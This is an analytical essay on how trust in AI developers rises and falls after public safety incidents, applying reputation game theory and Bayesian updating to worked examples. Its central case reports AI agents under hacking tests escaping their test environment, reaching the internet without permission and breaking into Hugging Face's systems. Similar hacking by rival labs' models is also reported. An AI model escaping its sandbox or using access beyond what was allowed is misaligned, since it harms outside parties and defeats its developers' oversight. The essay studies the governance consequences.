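# How trust in AI developers changes after public safety incidents

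## What it means to trust an AI developer

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. An outsider might conclude that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is careless and that nobody should take its word on safety again. Or they might conclude that testing dangerous abilities is risky work, which even a careful company would sometimes get wrong. Which conclusion people draw matters because hardly anyone outside a developer can inspect what it does. Customers, officials and competitors act on their beliefs about what sort of company it is, and a public accident is one of the few occasions when they get fresh evidence. Economists study how people revise such beliefs under the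 name of reputation, and psychologists study much the same thing as the loss and repair of trust.

### Two working definitions

Much research on trust starts from Denise Rousseau and colleagues' 1998 definition of it as a state of mind in which a person intends to "accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, an experimental study of broken trust, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) split this into a belief that the other party is able and honest and an intention to expose oneself to what they do. A person can hold the belief without the intention. A hospital manager may think a developer careful and still keep patient records out of its product, since a single mistake would be ruinous. The definition also requires vulnerability. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and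 Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, observe that someone with little to lose from an error may feel confident in a system without trusting it with anything important.

The other working definition treats trust as behavior rather than a state of mind, so that trusting someone means checking on them less. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, defend this definition because it makes trust easier to measure. Game theorists have usually inferred trust from cooperative choices, such as handing money to a stranger who may keep it, but this confuses trust with one of its effects. Defining trust by inner states is also a problem, because an observer may have no way to read them. An observer can, however, count how often one party monitors another. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the idea to users and AI developers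 in a formal model, where checking might mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how a system fared in an audit. *Caveat usor* (2023) describes a similar idea from philosophy, in which one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude and a person stops asking whether somebody or something is doing its job.

Counting checks can overstate trust, though, because people also stop checking when it costs too much or when they are denied access. The trust that an incident can damage includes something from each definition. To trust an AI developer is to be willing to rely on it without checking *because* one expects it to act with care.

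### What trust in a developer is not

Trusting a developer is different from liking it. People can admire a company's founder and still want the company inspected, and many people who dislike their bank trust it without reading its accounts.

Use is also a poor proxy for trust, although it is the easiest thing to measure. Bashir and colleagues criticize earlier models of AI governance for equating adoption with trust, when trust is only one influence on the decision to adopt a system. A firm may keep paying for a product it doubts because switching would be expensive. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a comparison of generative AI in Denmark and Romania, found similar levels of trust despite different levels of use.

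Trust in an AI developer is hardest to separate from trust in the AI system itself. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) treat the assistant and its developer as different targets of trust, and ask whether each is competent and has aims that fit the user's. In their example, a user thinks of a holiday-booking assistant as a friend who knows their tastes, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Even if the assistant works perfectly, the developer is at fault.

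Trust in the developer and trust in the system influence each other. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* cites a cross-national survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which confidence in the organisations developing AI, together with the perceived adequacy of regulation, was the strongest driver of trust in AI. Yet *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes, warns that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators are not interchangeable. If a poll found that "trust in AI" had dropped in August 2026, it would not show whether, or how far, trust in OpenAI had dropped.

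An incident that lowers trust in a developer corrects a mistake if people had trusted the developer more than it deserved. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) notes that, historically, a technology's actual safety and the public's confidence in it have rarely matched. Manzini and colleagues add that the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. An outside audit may therefore leave trust in a developer unchanged and still make it reasonable to deal with that developer, because people are now relying on the auditor and the law.

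### Types, choices and incidents

Outsiders cannot directly observe a developer's *type*, meaning its lasting disposition, so they have to infer it. Economic theory usually considers only a few types. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015), a survey of the field, distinguishes "commitment" types from a "normal" type. Here, a careful developer (a commitment type) acts safely even when that is against its interests, while an opportunistic developer (the normal type) acts safely only when that serves its interests. A developer's *reputation* is the probability that outsiders assign to its being careful.

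This picture is crude for a company with thousands of staff and changing management, but it shows why the problem is hard. As long as safety is profitable, careful and opportunistic developers behave the same way. They also say the same things. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, states that companies that invest substantially in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to.

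Outsiders look for moments when safety and gain conflict. *Restraint* is a visible choice to give up gain for safety, such as pausing a training run or withholding a release. After the July attack, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That counts as restraint if the company gave up something by delaying and did so for safety. A delay because the product was unfinished would not count, though the two can look the same from outside. *Defection* is a choice to put gain ahead of promised safety, such as skipping a promised test to meet a launch date.

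An *incident* is a publicly known event in which a developer's system or conduct caused harm or a serious risk of it. Restraint and defection are decisions, whereas an incident is an outcome that may or may not result from a defection. Perret and colleagues allow for the same distinction in their model, where a player whose strategy is to cooperate sometimes defects by mistake.

An invented example shows that a developer's incident record can be a poor guide to whether it cut corners. Suppose there are 200 developers, 100 careful and 100 opportunistic, and all the opportunistic ones cut corners this year. Cutting corners makes an incident four times as likely, so 20 opportunistic developers have one, compared with 5 careful ones. An incident is therefore evidence that a developer cut corners, but not proof, since 5 of the 25 developers with incidents did nothing wrong. Of the 175 developers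 without incidents, 80 (46 per cent) cut corners. An outsider who began the year thinking a developer was equally likely to be careful or opportunistic should lower their estimate of the chance that it is careful to 20 per cent after an incident, but raise it to only 54 per cent after a clean year. The exact figures depend on the numbers chosen, but as long as incidents are rare for both groups, an incident should generally reduce trust more than a clean year increases it.

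OpenAI had a stretch of clean record of this kind before July 2026, when the public learned that its agents had been breaking out. Axios reports that in May a team at the company had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and that in late June on-call staff investigated an alert and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Economists call this condition *imperfect monitoring*, which Mailath defines in an encyclopedia glossary as a situation in which players' past actions are not public information. Outsiders get noisy and often late signs of what a developer did.

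### Competence and integrity

Outsiders who agree that a developer was at fault still have to decide what kind of fault it was. A *competence failure* is harm caused by a lack of skill or control, and an *integrity failure* is harm caused by dishonesty or disregard of a promise. Kim and colleagues draw on earlier work about how people judge character to explain why the difference should matter so much. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but an unskilled person could never perform brilliantly, so they treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as weak evidence against it. They judge honesty the opposite way. They assume that a dishonest person will behave honestly when watched or when honesty is useful, so good conduct proves little. But they believe an honest person would not cheat in any circumstances, so they take a single act of cheating as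 proof of dishonesty.

If people judge companies as they judge persons, which is a question for experiments, a developer could survive several accidents but lose the public's trust over one broken promise. Much would then depend on whether an event is classified as a failure of competence or of integrity, which the damage alone does not settle. OpenAI's account of July describes a failure of competence, in which the leaders who handled a security problem early that month did not know what a team had noticed in May, or did not see what it meant. If documents showed instead that the leaders had understood it and carried on to protect a release date, the same break-in would be an integrity failure. A developer has an interest in having an event classified as a competence failure, and it also holds most of the documents.

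### Why the developer is the one on trial

Outsiders can sensibly trust or distrust a developer over its decisions about its AI agents, whatever they think about the agents themselves. The developer is the *principal*, the party that directs the systems and makes decisions about them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points to the discretion that developers keep over an assistant's behaviour, its memory and the thresholds at which somebody intervenes. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour in the July case as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Even if OpenAI itself did not attack anybody, it chose to run its tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and to resume them after the earlier security problem.

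Calling a developer a "principal" can mislead readers who know the term from economics, where the principal typically has less information than the agent, like a shareholder who cannot watch the manager. A developer may well lack information about its own AI agents, but it knows more than outsiders do about its own conduct. It has seen its internal tests and near misses, and it knows better than anybody what it would give up to keep a promise.

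Reputation models have the same arrangement. In the standard version, described in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture *Reputation Effects*, only one player has private information, which is its own type. That player stays in the game for a long time, values future payoffs almost as much as present ones, and faces a series of opponents who each play only briefly. This fits a developer and its customers fairly well. The developer expects to sell models for years, so it has a reason to pass up a quick gain today, while a customer choosing a supplier this month mostly wants to know whether the product is safe this month. Governments and rival laboratories fit the role of brief opponent badly because they are also around for the long run and can make threats and carry them out, and a rival has a hidden type of its own.

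### Who is watching, and what they can see

*The public* sees what companies, victims and journalists disclose. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July, so for five days people knew of an attack but not whose agents had carried it out. Many people already had little trust in AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

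Customers have daily experience of the product, which the public lacks, but it would not have helped them here. OpenAI states that the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. If that is right, a business that used the products every day in July saw nothing unusual. Manzini and colleagues list what users generally cannot see: how the technology works, what it optimises for, and which safety checks the developer has carried out.

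*Governments* can demand documents. Axios reports that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its records. Such demands give the best view anyone outside the company has, but they tend to come after an incident and can uncover only what someone at the company wrote down.

*Rival laboratories* run similar tests on similar systems, though they cannot subpoena anyone. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that models of their own had also hacked real-world systems during testing. A rival is therefore in a good position to judge how often a careful developer has an accident, the rate assumed to be 5 in 100 in the invented example. Its public statements may be less reliable than its private judgment, because it competes for the same customers.

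All four groups rely on outside investigators, whose view is also limited. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the July events. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), but the warning signs began in May. Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the system's design, the company's practices and third-party oversight, but they would consider even all of this a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof.

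### What each kind of evidence can show

Reputation models show what a consistent reasoner should conclude from an incident or a pause, given assumptions about the types of developer and how noisy the signals are. They can't show how far real people's trust falls. Simulations add many users and developers who learn from experience, so they can show which habits survive when checking takes little or much effort, but the researcher chooses the effort levels and penalties that drive the result.

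Experiments isolate causes best because researchers randomly assign who sees which failure, but they are less realistic than actual incidents. The 364 people in the study by Freel and colleagues each viewed 14 images and rated an image classifier that made at most one error. No company had broken a promise to them, and nobody asked them again six months later. The 2026 cases involve real companies with a great deal at stake, but they have no comparison group. If a government acts in September, after an incident in July and a product launch in between, the order of events alone can't establish which of them prompted it to act.

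Surveys can measure how much trust a developer lost, and for how long, if people were asked the same question about that developer before and after the incident, but often they weren't. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, found 29 studies centred on trust in AI, which defined it in several different ways. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, uses a single coding question for trust in models and trust in the companies that make them, so a change in the answers could come from either. Sales and cancellation figures are more reliable, but they measure use, and people have reasons besides trust for staying or leaving. The only evidence on distrust that lasts ten or twenty years comes from older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, whose customers, regulators and accidents may not be similar enough to those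 of AI developers for the comparison to hold.

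## Theory: what outsiders learn from restraint and from a single defection

How far an incident should lower someone's opinion of a developer depends on a comparison between two chances: the chance of such an incident at a careful developer, and the chance of one at an opportunistic developer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this comparison into a number. The rule is simplest with odds. A belief of 0.5 that a developer is careful means odds of 1 to 1, and a belief of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Revising the belief then takes one multiplication:

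new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if careful ÷ chance of the evidence if opportunistic)

### The price of one incident

In the invented example of 200 developers, the yearly chance of an incident was 5 per cent for careful developers and 20 per cent for opportunistic ones. An incident therefore multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or a quarter, which lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.20. A year without an incident multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or 1.1875, which raises the probability only to 0.54.

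The incident divides the odds by four, and eight clean years multiply them by 3.95, so the developer needs about eight clean years to get back to where it was. This is true whatever the starting point. An admirer who began at 0.90 falls only to 0.69, but still takes about eight clean years to return to 0.90.

The fall is much bigger than the rise because an incident is much less likely than a clean year. A consistent reasoner can't expect to end the year with a higher or lower opinion than they started with; if they did, they should change their opinion now. At a belief of 0.5, the chance of an incident is 12.5 per cent and the chance of a clean year is 87.5 per cent, seven times as large. For the average to stay at 0.5, the fall after an incident (0.30) has to be seven times the rise after a clean year (0.043).

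The asymmetry between incidents and clean years arises because incidents are rare, and it can reverse when the events are common. Suppose careful developers have some minor fault in 60 per cent of years and opportunistic ones in 90 per cent. A year with a fault then multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by two-thirds, while a year without one multiplies them by four.

The figure of eight years also depends on outsiders hearing about every incident. If opportunistic developers hide half of theirs, outsiders see incidents at 10 per cent of them a year instead of 20. One visible incident then cuts the belief from 0.50 to 0.33, a smaller fall than when every incident is visible. But a clean year raises it from 0.50 to only 0.51, because some developers that appear clean have hidden an incident, so undoing the effect of the visible incident takes about thirteen years.

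The calculation treats each year as independent. A second, unrelated incident would cut the belief from 0.20 to 0.06, but a second break-in that follows from the same flaw as the first adds little evidence. The calculation also assumes that a company's type never changes. If new managers take over in year three, the clean years that follow are evidence about them, so outsiders cannot simply add those years to the old record.

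The weakest input is probably the 5 per cent rate of serious incidents among careful AI developers, because nobody has a good figure for it. If the true rate were 15 per cent, an incident would lower the belief that a developer is careful only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.43. Anyone who considers Anthropic or Meta careful has reason, after those companies' own admissions, to think such incidents are more common among careful developers than they had supposed.

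### Why a pause may prove nothing

After an incident, a developer will often want to do something more convincing than wait eight years. It can pause a training run or hold back a product. Suppose a careful developer would always show restraint in this situation and an opportunistic one would do so with probability q. If outsiders' belief before the pause is m, then afterwards it is

m ÷ (m + (1 − m)q)

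Suppose m, the belief after one incident, is 0.2. If every opportunist would also pause, q is 1 and the belief stays at 0.2, so outsiders learn nothing. If half of them would, the belief rises to 0.33, about as much as it would after four clean years. If only one in ten would, it rises to 0.71.

How much outsiders learn from a pause therefore depends on q, which in turn depends on what a pause costs an opportunist and what it gains by pausing. If a pause costs 100 million dollars in lost sales but preserves 300 million in contracts with nervous customers, an opportunist will pause because it profits from doing so. If the pause costs 500 million instead, an opportunist will keep selling and only a careful developer will pause. Restraint is informative only when at least some opportunists would have found it too costly. Even a large sacrifice may not meet this condition, because an opportunist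 will make it for a larger reward.

Opportunists pause to avoid being identified, even though outsiders learn nothing from the pause and so trust them no more than before. If everybody expects both types to pause, outsiders conclude that a developer that carries on is opportunistic.

In a similar example by Mailath, customers think a firm might be one of three types: one that always makes a high effort, one that never does, and a normal firm that does so only because customers would otherwise leave. They initially give these types probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. One period of high effort rules out the type that never tries and raises the probability of the type that always does from 0.2 to 0.25. That probability then stays at 0.25 however long the high effort continues, because the two remaining types behave identically.

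Outsiders can't learn much from OpenAI's delay of its Astra model after the July attack, because an opportunistic company in the same position would also have had strong reasons to delay. Another break-in within weeks could have hurt it more than a late launch. The delay may have been entirely sincere, but outsiders could have learned more from the same delay in May, before the company was under scrutiny.

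### Good conduct until near the end

The formula doesn't explain where q comes from, but two papers published side by side in 1982 showed how it arises. Both responded to the economist Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store that faces a fixed number of potential competitors, one after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market. If it enters, the store can fight a price war, which hurts both, or share the market.

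Selten showed that if everyone knows the store's true interests, the store will give way to every entrant, even though fighting the early ones seems a sensible way to scare off the rest. When the last entrant arrives, there is nobody left to scare, so the store gives way. Fighting the second-last entrant would not change that outcome, so the store gives way again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entrant, back to the first.

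Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one assumption by letting the entrants believe, with some small probability, that the store enjoys fighting. For AI developers, fighting corresponds to restraint, because both require a sacrifice today and can bring benefits through their effect on later observers. Giving way corresponds to defection. The match is imperfect because the store only has to act when someone challenges it, whereas a developer can defect on people who already trust it. But Kreps and Wilson found nearly the same result in a version where both sides move at the same time, which is closer to a developer's situation.

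Their worked case starts with a belief of 0.1 that the store is the fighting type. An entrant gains half a unit if the store gives way and loses half a unit if it fights, so it enters only if it thinks giving way is more likely than not. Play then goes like this:

1. With more than four entrants left, even an ordinary store would fight for certain, because giving way once would expose it and invite everybody else in. Entrants know this and stay out. Since nobody tests the store, the belief stays at 0.1.
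2. With four left, an ordinary store would fight with probability 7/9. Entry is still a bad bet and the entrant stays out.
3. With three left, an ordinary store would fight with probability 1/3, and the entrant comes in. If the store fights, the belief rises to 0.25, which is the formula above with m = 0.1 and q = 1/3.
4. With two left, the entrant is indifferent and may or may not come in. If it does and the store fights again, the belief rises to 0.5.
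5. Against the last entrant, an ordinary store always gives way.

An ordinary store that faces a challenge at both the third-last and second-last stage keeps its reputation only one time in nine. Before that, it may have kept it for hundreds of rounds. Kreps and Wilson calculate that entrants stay out as long as more than ten rounds remain, even when they begin with a belief of one in a thousand. The length of the final phase depends on the initial belief and the payoffs. It doesn't grow with the length of the game, as Alexander Wolitzky points out in *Lecture 9* (2024), from an MIT course on game theory, so imitation takes up nearly all of a long game.

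The companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), reached the same pattern from a different kind of doubt. In its model, no profit-seeking store likes price wars, but stores differ in how much a fight costs them, and entrants slightly suspect that the store follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing the market. That suspicion is enough to make fighting worthwhile early on, until few markets remain. Applied to a developer, this means it is enough for outsiders to think the company might follow its written safety policy mechanically, even when doing so hurts the company. They don't have to believe that it cares about safety.

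Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger sacrifices, when the firm has more occasions to use it and cares more about the future. Kreps and Wilson calculated the minimum patience required. If an unchallenged round is worth *a* to the store and a fight costs it 1, the store won't imitate when it gives the next round less than 1/(*a* + 1) of the weight it gives this one. With *a* = 2, the threshold is one third.

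No AI developer has a known last round, but any point after which its leaders stop caring about future trust would be equivalent. A company may be about to run out of money or sell itself. An executive may be leaving with a bonus paid before the consequences appear. A law may require outside audits, so that customers rely on the auditor and the developer gains less from its own reputation. Or a developer may get so far ahead technically that it no longer needs the goodwill of customers or governments, which would be the worst time for outsiders to discover its type. The developer is also likely to see such a point coming before outsiders do.

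Another worry is that every round in these models has the same stakes. If one decision were worth more than all the others combined, an opportunist would have good reason to behave well on every small decision and defect on the big one. Outsiders who see a developer run ten promised tests when doing so delays a product by a week learn little about what it would do when a test might lose it a year's lead.

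Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that their result depends heavily on the starting doubt. They suspected that an analyst could get almost any result from a long game by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they thought game theory offered no help in choosing it. For example, a small chance that the store always gives way doesn't change the outcome. Anyone who applies the model to a developer therefore has to justify, on grounds outside the model, the belief that a careful type might exist.

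### How often restraint can surprise people

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, avoided much of this difficulty by asking how many times outsiders can fail to expect restraint from a developer that always shows it, rather than working out exactly how everyone behaves. The answer holds whatever other types of developer outsiders imagine, as long as they give this careful type some probability above zero.

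Wolitzky's lecture has a short proof. As before, m is the belief that the developer is careful. Let p be the overall probability that outsiders give to seeing restraint this time, from either type of developer. If they see it, Bayes' rule changes the belief from m to m ÷ p. (This is the same formula as for a pause, since p equals m + (1 − m)q.) Restraint is a surprise if outsiders gave it a probability below 0.5, and a surprise more than doubles the belief because m is divided by a number below 0.5.

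Start with a belief of 0.01. After one surprise it is above 0.02, then above 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, and after six surprises it is above 0.64. A seventh would push it above 1.28, and no probability can exceed 1, so there can be at most six. In general, n surprises require that the prior belief divided by the threshold n times is no more than 1, which gives

n ≤ ln(prior) ÷ ln(threshold)

For a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.6. The surprises can come at any time, with any number of occasions between them on which outsiders expect restraint and get it.

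The threshold is the level of confidence at which an outsider becomes willing to rely on the developer. The payoffs in Mailath's example imply a threshold of 0.5, because a customer who buys the expensive product gains as much from high effort as they lose from low effort. Where a defection would be much worse than a disappointing purchase, outsiders will want more confidence, and the bound gets loose very quickly:

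| Prior belief that the developer is careful | Most surprises, threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 15 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 43 | 458 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 65 | 687 |

A sceptical customer choosing a writing assistant could come to trust a developer after seeing it make a few large sacrifices in public. An official who requires 99 per cent confidence before exempting the developer from inspection might need to see hundreds, and a developer gets few chances a year to make one.

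Fudenberg and Levine used the bound to show that a sufficiently patient player does almost as well as if it could publicly commit to its best course of action. How patient it must be depends on how long the doubters hold out. Suppose customers refuse to rely on a developer for six years and trust it fully ever after. If the developer values each year at 95 per cent of the year before, it still gets about 74 per cent of what full trust from the start would have been worth. At 80 per cent, it gets only 26 per cent, and an impatient management may decide that restraint isn't worth it. The developer also has to survive that long. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that a reputation may never form if play can stop before outsiders have used up their surprises.

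Wolitzky notes that, in the theorem, repeated restraint convinces outsiders that they will see restraint again but need not convince them that the developer is committed to it. They may think the developer is an opportunist that shows restraint because it has a great deal to lose. The distinction hardly matters to a customer who only needs the product to be safe this month, but it matters a lot to anyone worried about what the developer will do when it has less to lose.

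The proof also assumes, like the standard model, that each opponent plays only briefly, which is a poor description of governments. A government that inspects a developer every year may see nothing but restraint and still suspect that the restraint would end with the inspections. No number of good reports can remove that suspicion, because the government never observes the developer without inspections. Governments also have their own reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson analysed a version in which each side is unsure how tough the other is. It became a game of chicken, in which both sides accept losses in the hope that the other will give in first.

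### One defection, and careful developers who err

In the basic models, a single observed defection destroys a developer's reputation for being careful. These models assume that a careful developer never defects, so after a defection outsiders put the probability that the developer is careful at zero, whether it was 0.10 or 0.99 before. Later restraint can't raise it, because each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Kreps and Wilson accepted that reputations in their model were easy to destroy, and thought this was part of what made them effective: "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility."

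The loss is permanent partly because of an assumption in the model. Once entrants are certain that a store is ordinary, they expect it to give way every time. If it then fights, they have seen something they had given zero probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should believe next. Kreps and Wilson assumed that the entrants would ignore the fight, but acknowledged that the model also works if a fight at that stage restores some of the doubt.

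The larger problem is the assumption that careful developers never do anything that looks like a defection. A careful company can skip a promised test because two teams misunderstood each other. In lecture slides titled *On Reputation with Imperfect Monitoring*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson work through a simple case in which outsiders usually see the true action but have a small probability of seeing the opposite one. Suppose that probability is 5 per cent, the belief starts at 0.5, and outsiders think an opportunist defects half the time. An apparent defection then lowers the belief to 0.09. That is a very large drop, but the belief no longer falls to zero, so later good conduct can raise it.

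The result changes a great deal with what outsiders think opportunists are doing at the time. If they think that even an opportunist would defect only 1 per cent of the time, the same apparent defection lowers the belief from 0.50 to 0.46, since nearly all such sightings must be mistakes. A skipped test in a quiet month, when a developer had nothing to gain by skipping it, should therefore do little damage. The same lapse a week before a major launch should do a lot. (Over a very long run noise has another effect, which Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, describe: an opportunist's small defections eventually give it away.)

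Sometimes a careful developer breaks a promise for a good reason. In *Building Trust in Government*, Acharya, Grillo and Pei (2021) studied the political version of this, in which a trustworthy government imposes high taxes only in a crisis and a self-interested one also imposes them at other times. If the government handles a crisis well, citizens can't tell whether there was one. Similarly, a developer might release a model before a promised review because defenders urgently need it to repair software under attack.

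If such emergencies arise in 10 per cent of years, and an opportunist breaks its promise in every emergency and in half of all other years, it breaks its promise in 55 per cent of years. A broken promise then multiplies the odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.55 and lowers the belief from 0.50 to 0.15. A kept promise doubles the odds, so three kept promises more than make up for one broken promise. If emergencies arise in 30 per cent of years instead, a broken promise lowers the belief only to 0.32.

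Two types of developer may also be too few. Suppose outsiders think a developer could be careful and skilled (probability 0.50), well-meaning but clumsy (0.25) or opportunistic (0.25). The skilled type has incidents in 5 per cent of years, and the other two in 20 per cent. After an incident, the probabilities become 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. With only two types, outsiders would have been 80 per cent sure of bad faith. With three, they think there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer means well, although they expect just as many accidents as before. Adding the third type should therefore leave a customer just as wary of another break-in, but it should make a difference to someone deciding whether to believe the developer's account of the incident. Costly restraint afterwards could help that person tell a clumsy developer from an opportunistic one, whereas the incident could not, because both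 types have incidents equally often.

When outsiders forgive breaches that a careful developer might have committed in an emergency, an opportunistic developer can commit them too, unless someone can check afterwards whether the emergency was real. Acharya and colleagues found that a self-interested government gains more from its reputation when crises are more frequent, because each unjustified tax damages that reputation less and the government can exploit citizens' trust for longer. The same would apply to a developer if each of its breaches might have been a response to an emergency.

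## Theory: whether lost trust can return

Noisy signs of conduct protect a developer from ruin over one bad sign, but over a long period the same noise works against an opportunistic developer. Cripps and colleagues proved that if outsiders see only noisy signs and a developer's type never changes, an opportunistic developer eventually loses its reputation for care, however good that reputation was at the start, because outsiders learn its type. Whether trust can return after that depends largely on whether outsiders think a developer can change.

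### How small lapses add up

In their example, put in terms of AI, a developer meets a new customer in each round. The developer either works carefully or cuts corners, and the customer either relies on the product or takes precautions. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Customer relies | Customer takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

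Cutting corners earns the developer one unit more whatever the customer does. The customer gains from relying on the developer only if the chance of careful work is above one half. If they met only once and the customer knew the developer was an opportunist, the developer would cut corners, the customer would take precautions, and each would get 1. Both would do better if the developer worked carefully and the customer relied on it.

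Customers never see the developer's choice, only a public report, which is more often favourable after careful work. An opportunist can't keep imitating a careful developer in every round. If customers expected careful work from both types, they would attribute any bad report to bad luck and leave their belief unchanged. The opportunist would then lose nothing from a bad report, so it would start cutting corners. It therefore has to cut corners at least some of the time, which makes its reports slightly worse on average than a careful developer's.

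An example with invented numbers shows how little a single lapse damages trust. A bad report follows careful work 10 per cent of the time and cut corners 50 per cent of the time. Customers are 99 per cent sure that the developer is careful, and they think an opportunist would cut corners in one round out of ten. The chance of a bad report is then 10 per cent if the developer is careful and 14 per cent if it is an opportunist. One bad report therefore lowers customers' belief that the developer is careful only from 0.990 to 0.986, which does little to deter an opportunist. But if the developer really is an opportunist and keeps cutting corners at that rate, the belief will typically fall to one half after about 570 reports, good and bad, which would take eleven years at one report a week.

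If customers could see every choice, an opportunist might keep its reputation forever. Cutting corners even once would expose it and customers would take precautions from then on, so a patient opportunist would never do so. This deterrent disappears when customers see only noisy signals of those choices, because cutting corners once no longer gives the opportunist away.

The theorem applies to opportunists. A careful developer's reputation tends to rise in the same model, so a lasting loss of trust there means that outsiders have learned that the developer is an opportunist. A lucky run of good reports can revive an exposed opportunist's reputation, but only temporarily. The theorem also doesn't apply where careful work is in the developer's immediate interest. If every cut corner in the example brought a guaranteed fine of 2, even an opportunist would work carefully, and customers would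 not need to know its type.

The assumption that a careful developer never cuts corners matters too. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) drops it. Every type of player is tempted to cheat, and the types differ only in how much they lose by acting honestly. Even the type that loses least must sometimes cheat, because otherwise nobody would gain by being mistaken for it. Cheating therefore never fully reveals a player's type, so a player can benefit from outsiders' doubt again however often it has cheated.

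### Why a patient developer still profits

Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's finding, which they extended to noisy observation in 1992, that a sufficiently patient player does almost as well as if it could commit itself to good conduct. Fudenberg and Levine add up payoffs from the first day, with early rounds counting most, while Cripps and colleagues look at the distant future. If a developer values each year at 95 per cent of the year before, the first sixty years make up 95 per cent of the total. A reputation that collapses in year 61 is therefore worth nearly as much to the developer today as a permanent one, though the collapse would still matter to its customers at that time.

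Cripps and colleagues also explain why the developer doesn't act to save its reputation. The lower the belief, the more patient a developer must be for good conduct to be worthwhile. As the belief falls, the patience required eventually exceeds the developer's patience.

### Trust when the type can change

Cripps and colleagues concluded that a theory of lasting reputations needs a source of new uncertainty about types. *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) supplied one by letting the government's type change. In the model, households decide whether to produce goods, and the government then either takes a moderate tax or confiscates everything. A trustworthy government always takes the moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can choose either. At the start of each period, there is a small chance that one type has replaced the other without households seeing the change.

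After a confiscation, households know that the government was opportunistic, but it may have changed since. If it has a 10 per cent chance each year of changing for the better, their belief that it is trustworthy restarts at 10 per cent instead of zero.

Phelan shows that the only stable outcome is then for an opportunistic government to confiscate with some probability, so that households can't be sure what it will do. If they were sure that it would confiscate, few would produce, and there would be little to take. The government could then earn the best possible reputation by holding back for a single period, giving up very little, so it would do better not to confiscate. If households were sure that it would not confiscate, doing so would not harm its reputation, and it would confiscate.

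Suppose households produce willingly when they think the government is at least as likely to behave well as to betray them, and a trustworthy government has a 5 per cent chance each year of turning opportunistic. In the first year after a betrayal, an opportunistic government betrays again with probability 0.56. After a year without betrayal, households' belief that the government is trustworthy rises to 0.27, and the probability that an opportunist betrays rises to 0.68. After a second good year the belief is 0.56, and an opportunist now betrays for certain, because everyone is producing and it would gain nothing from a better reputation. A third good year therefore shows that the government was trustworthy that year, and the belief rises to 0.95, allowing for the 5 per cent chance that it has since turned. As long as no new betrayal occurs, households face a 50 per cent risk of betrayal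 in each of the first two years, 44 per cent in the third and 5 per cent in the fourth.

Outsiders with higher standards take much longer to trust again. If households needed 90 per cent confidence, they would reach it only after twelve good years. So a customer who can tolerate some risk could return to a developer long before a regulator would stop inspecting it. Recovery also slows as changes of type become rarer, and the time it takes grows without limit as the chance of a change for the better approaches zero.

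*Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a firm is either competent or inept and an outside process sometimes redraws its type. If the type is never redrawn, the firm eventually makes no effort in the simplest kinds of equilibrium, because a long good record makes its reputation too secure to need defending. The firm also makes no effort if its type is redrawn every period, because its record then gives no information about its present type.

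Phelan acknowledges that his model leaves out a common pattern, in which trust falls before any betrayal. He suspects this pattern would appear if households could see when the government badly needed money. Customers of an AI developer might likewise grow wary on learning that the company was nearly out of cash, even if it had kept every promise.

### A worked recovery path

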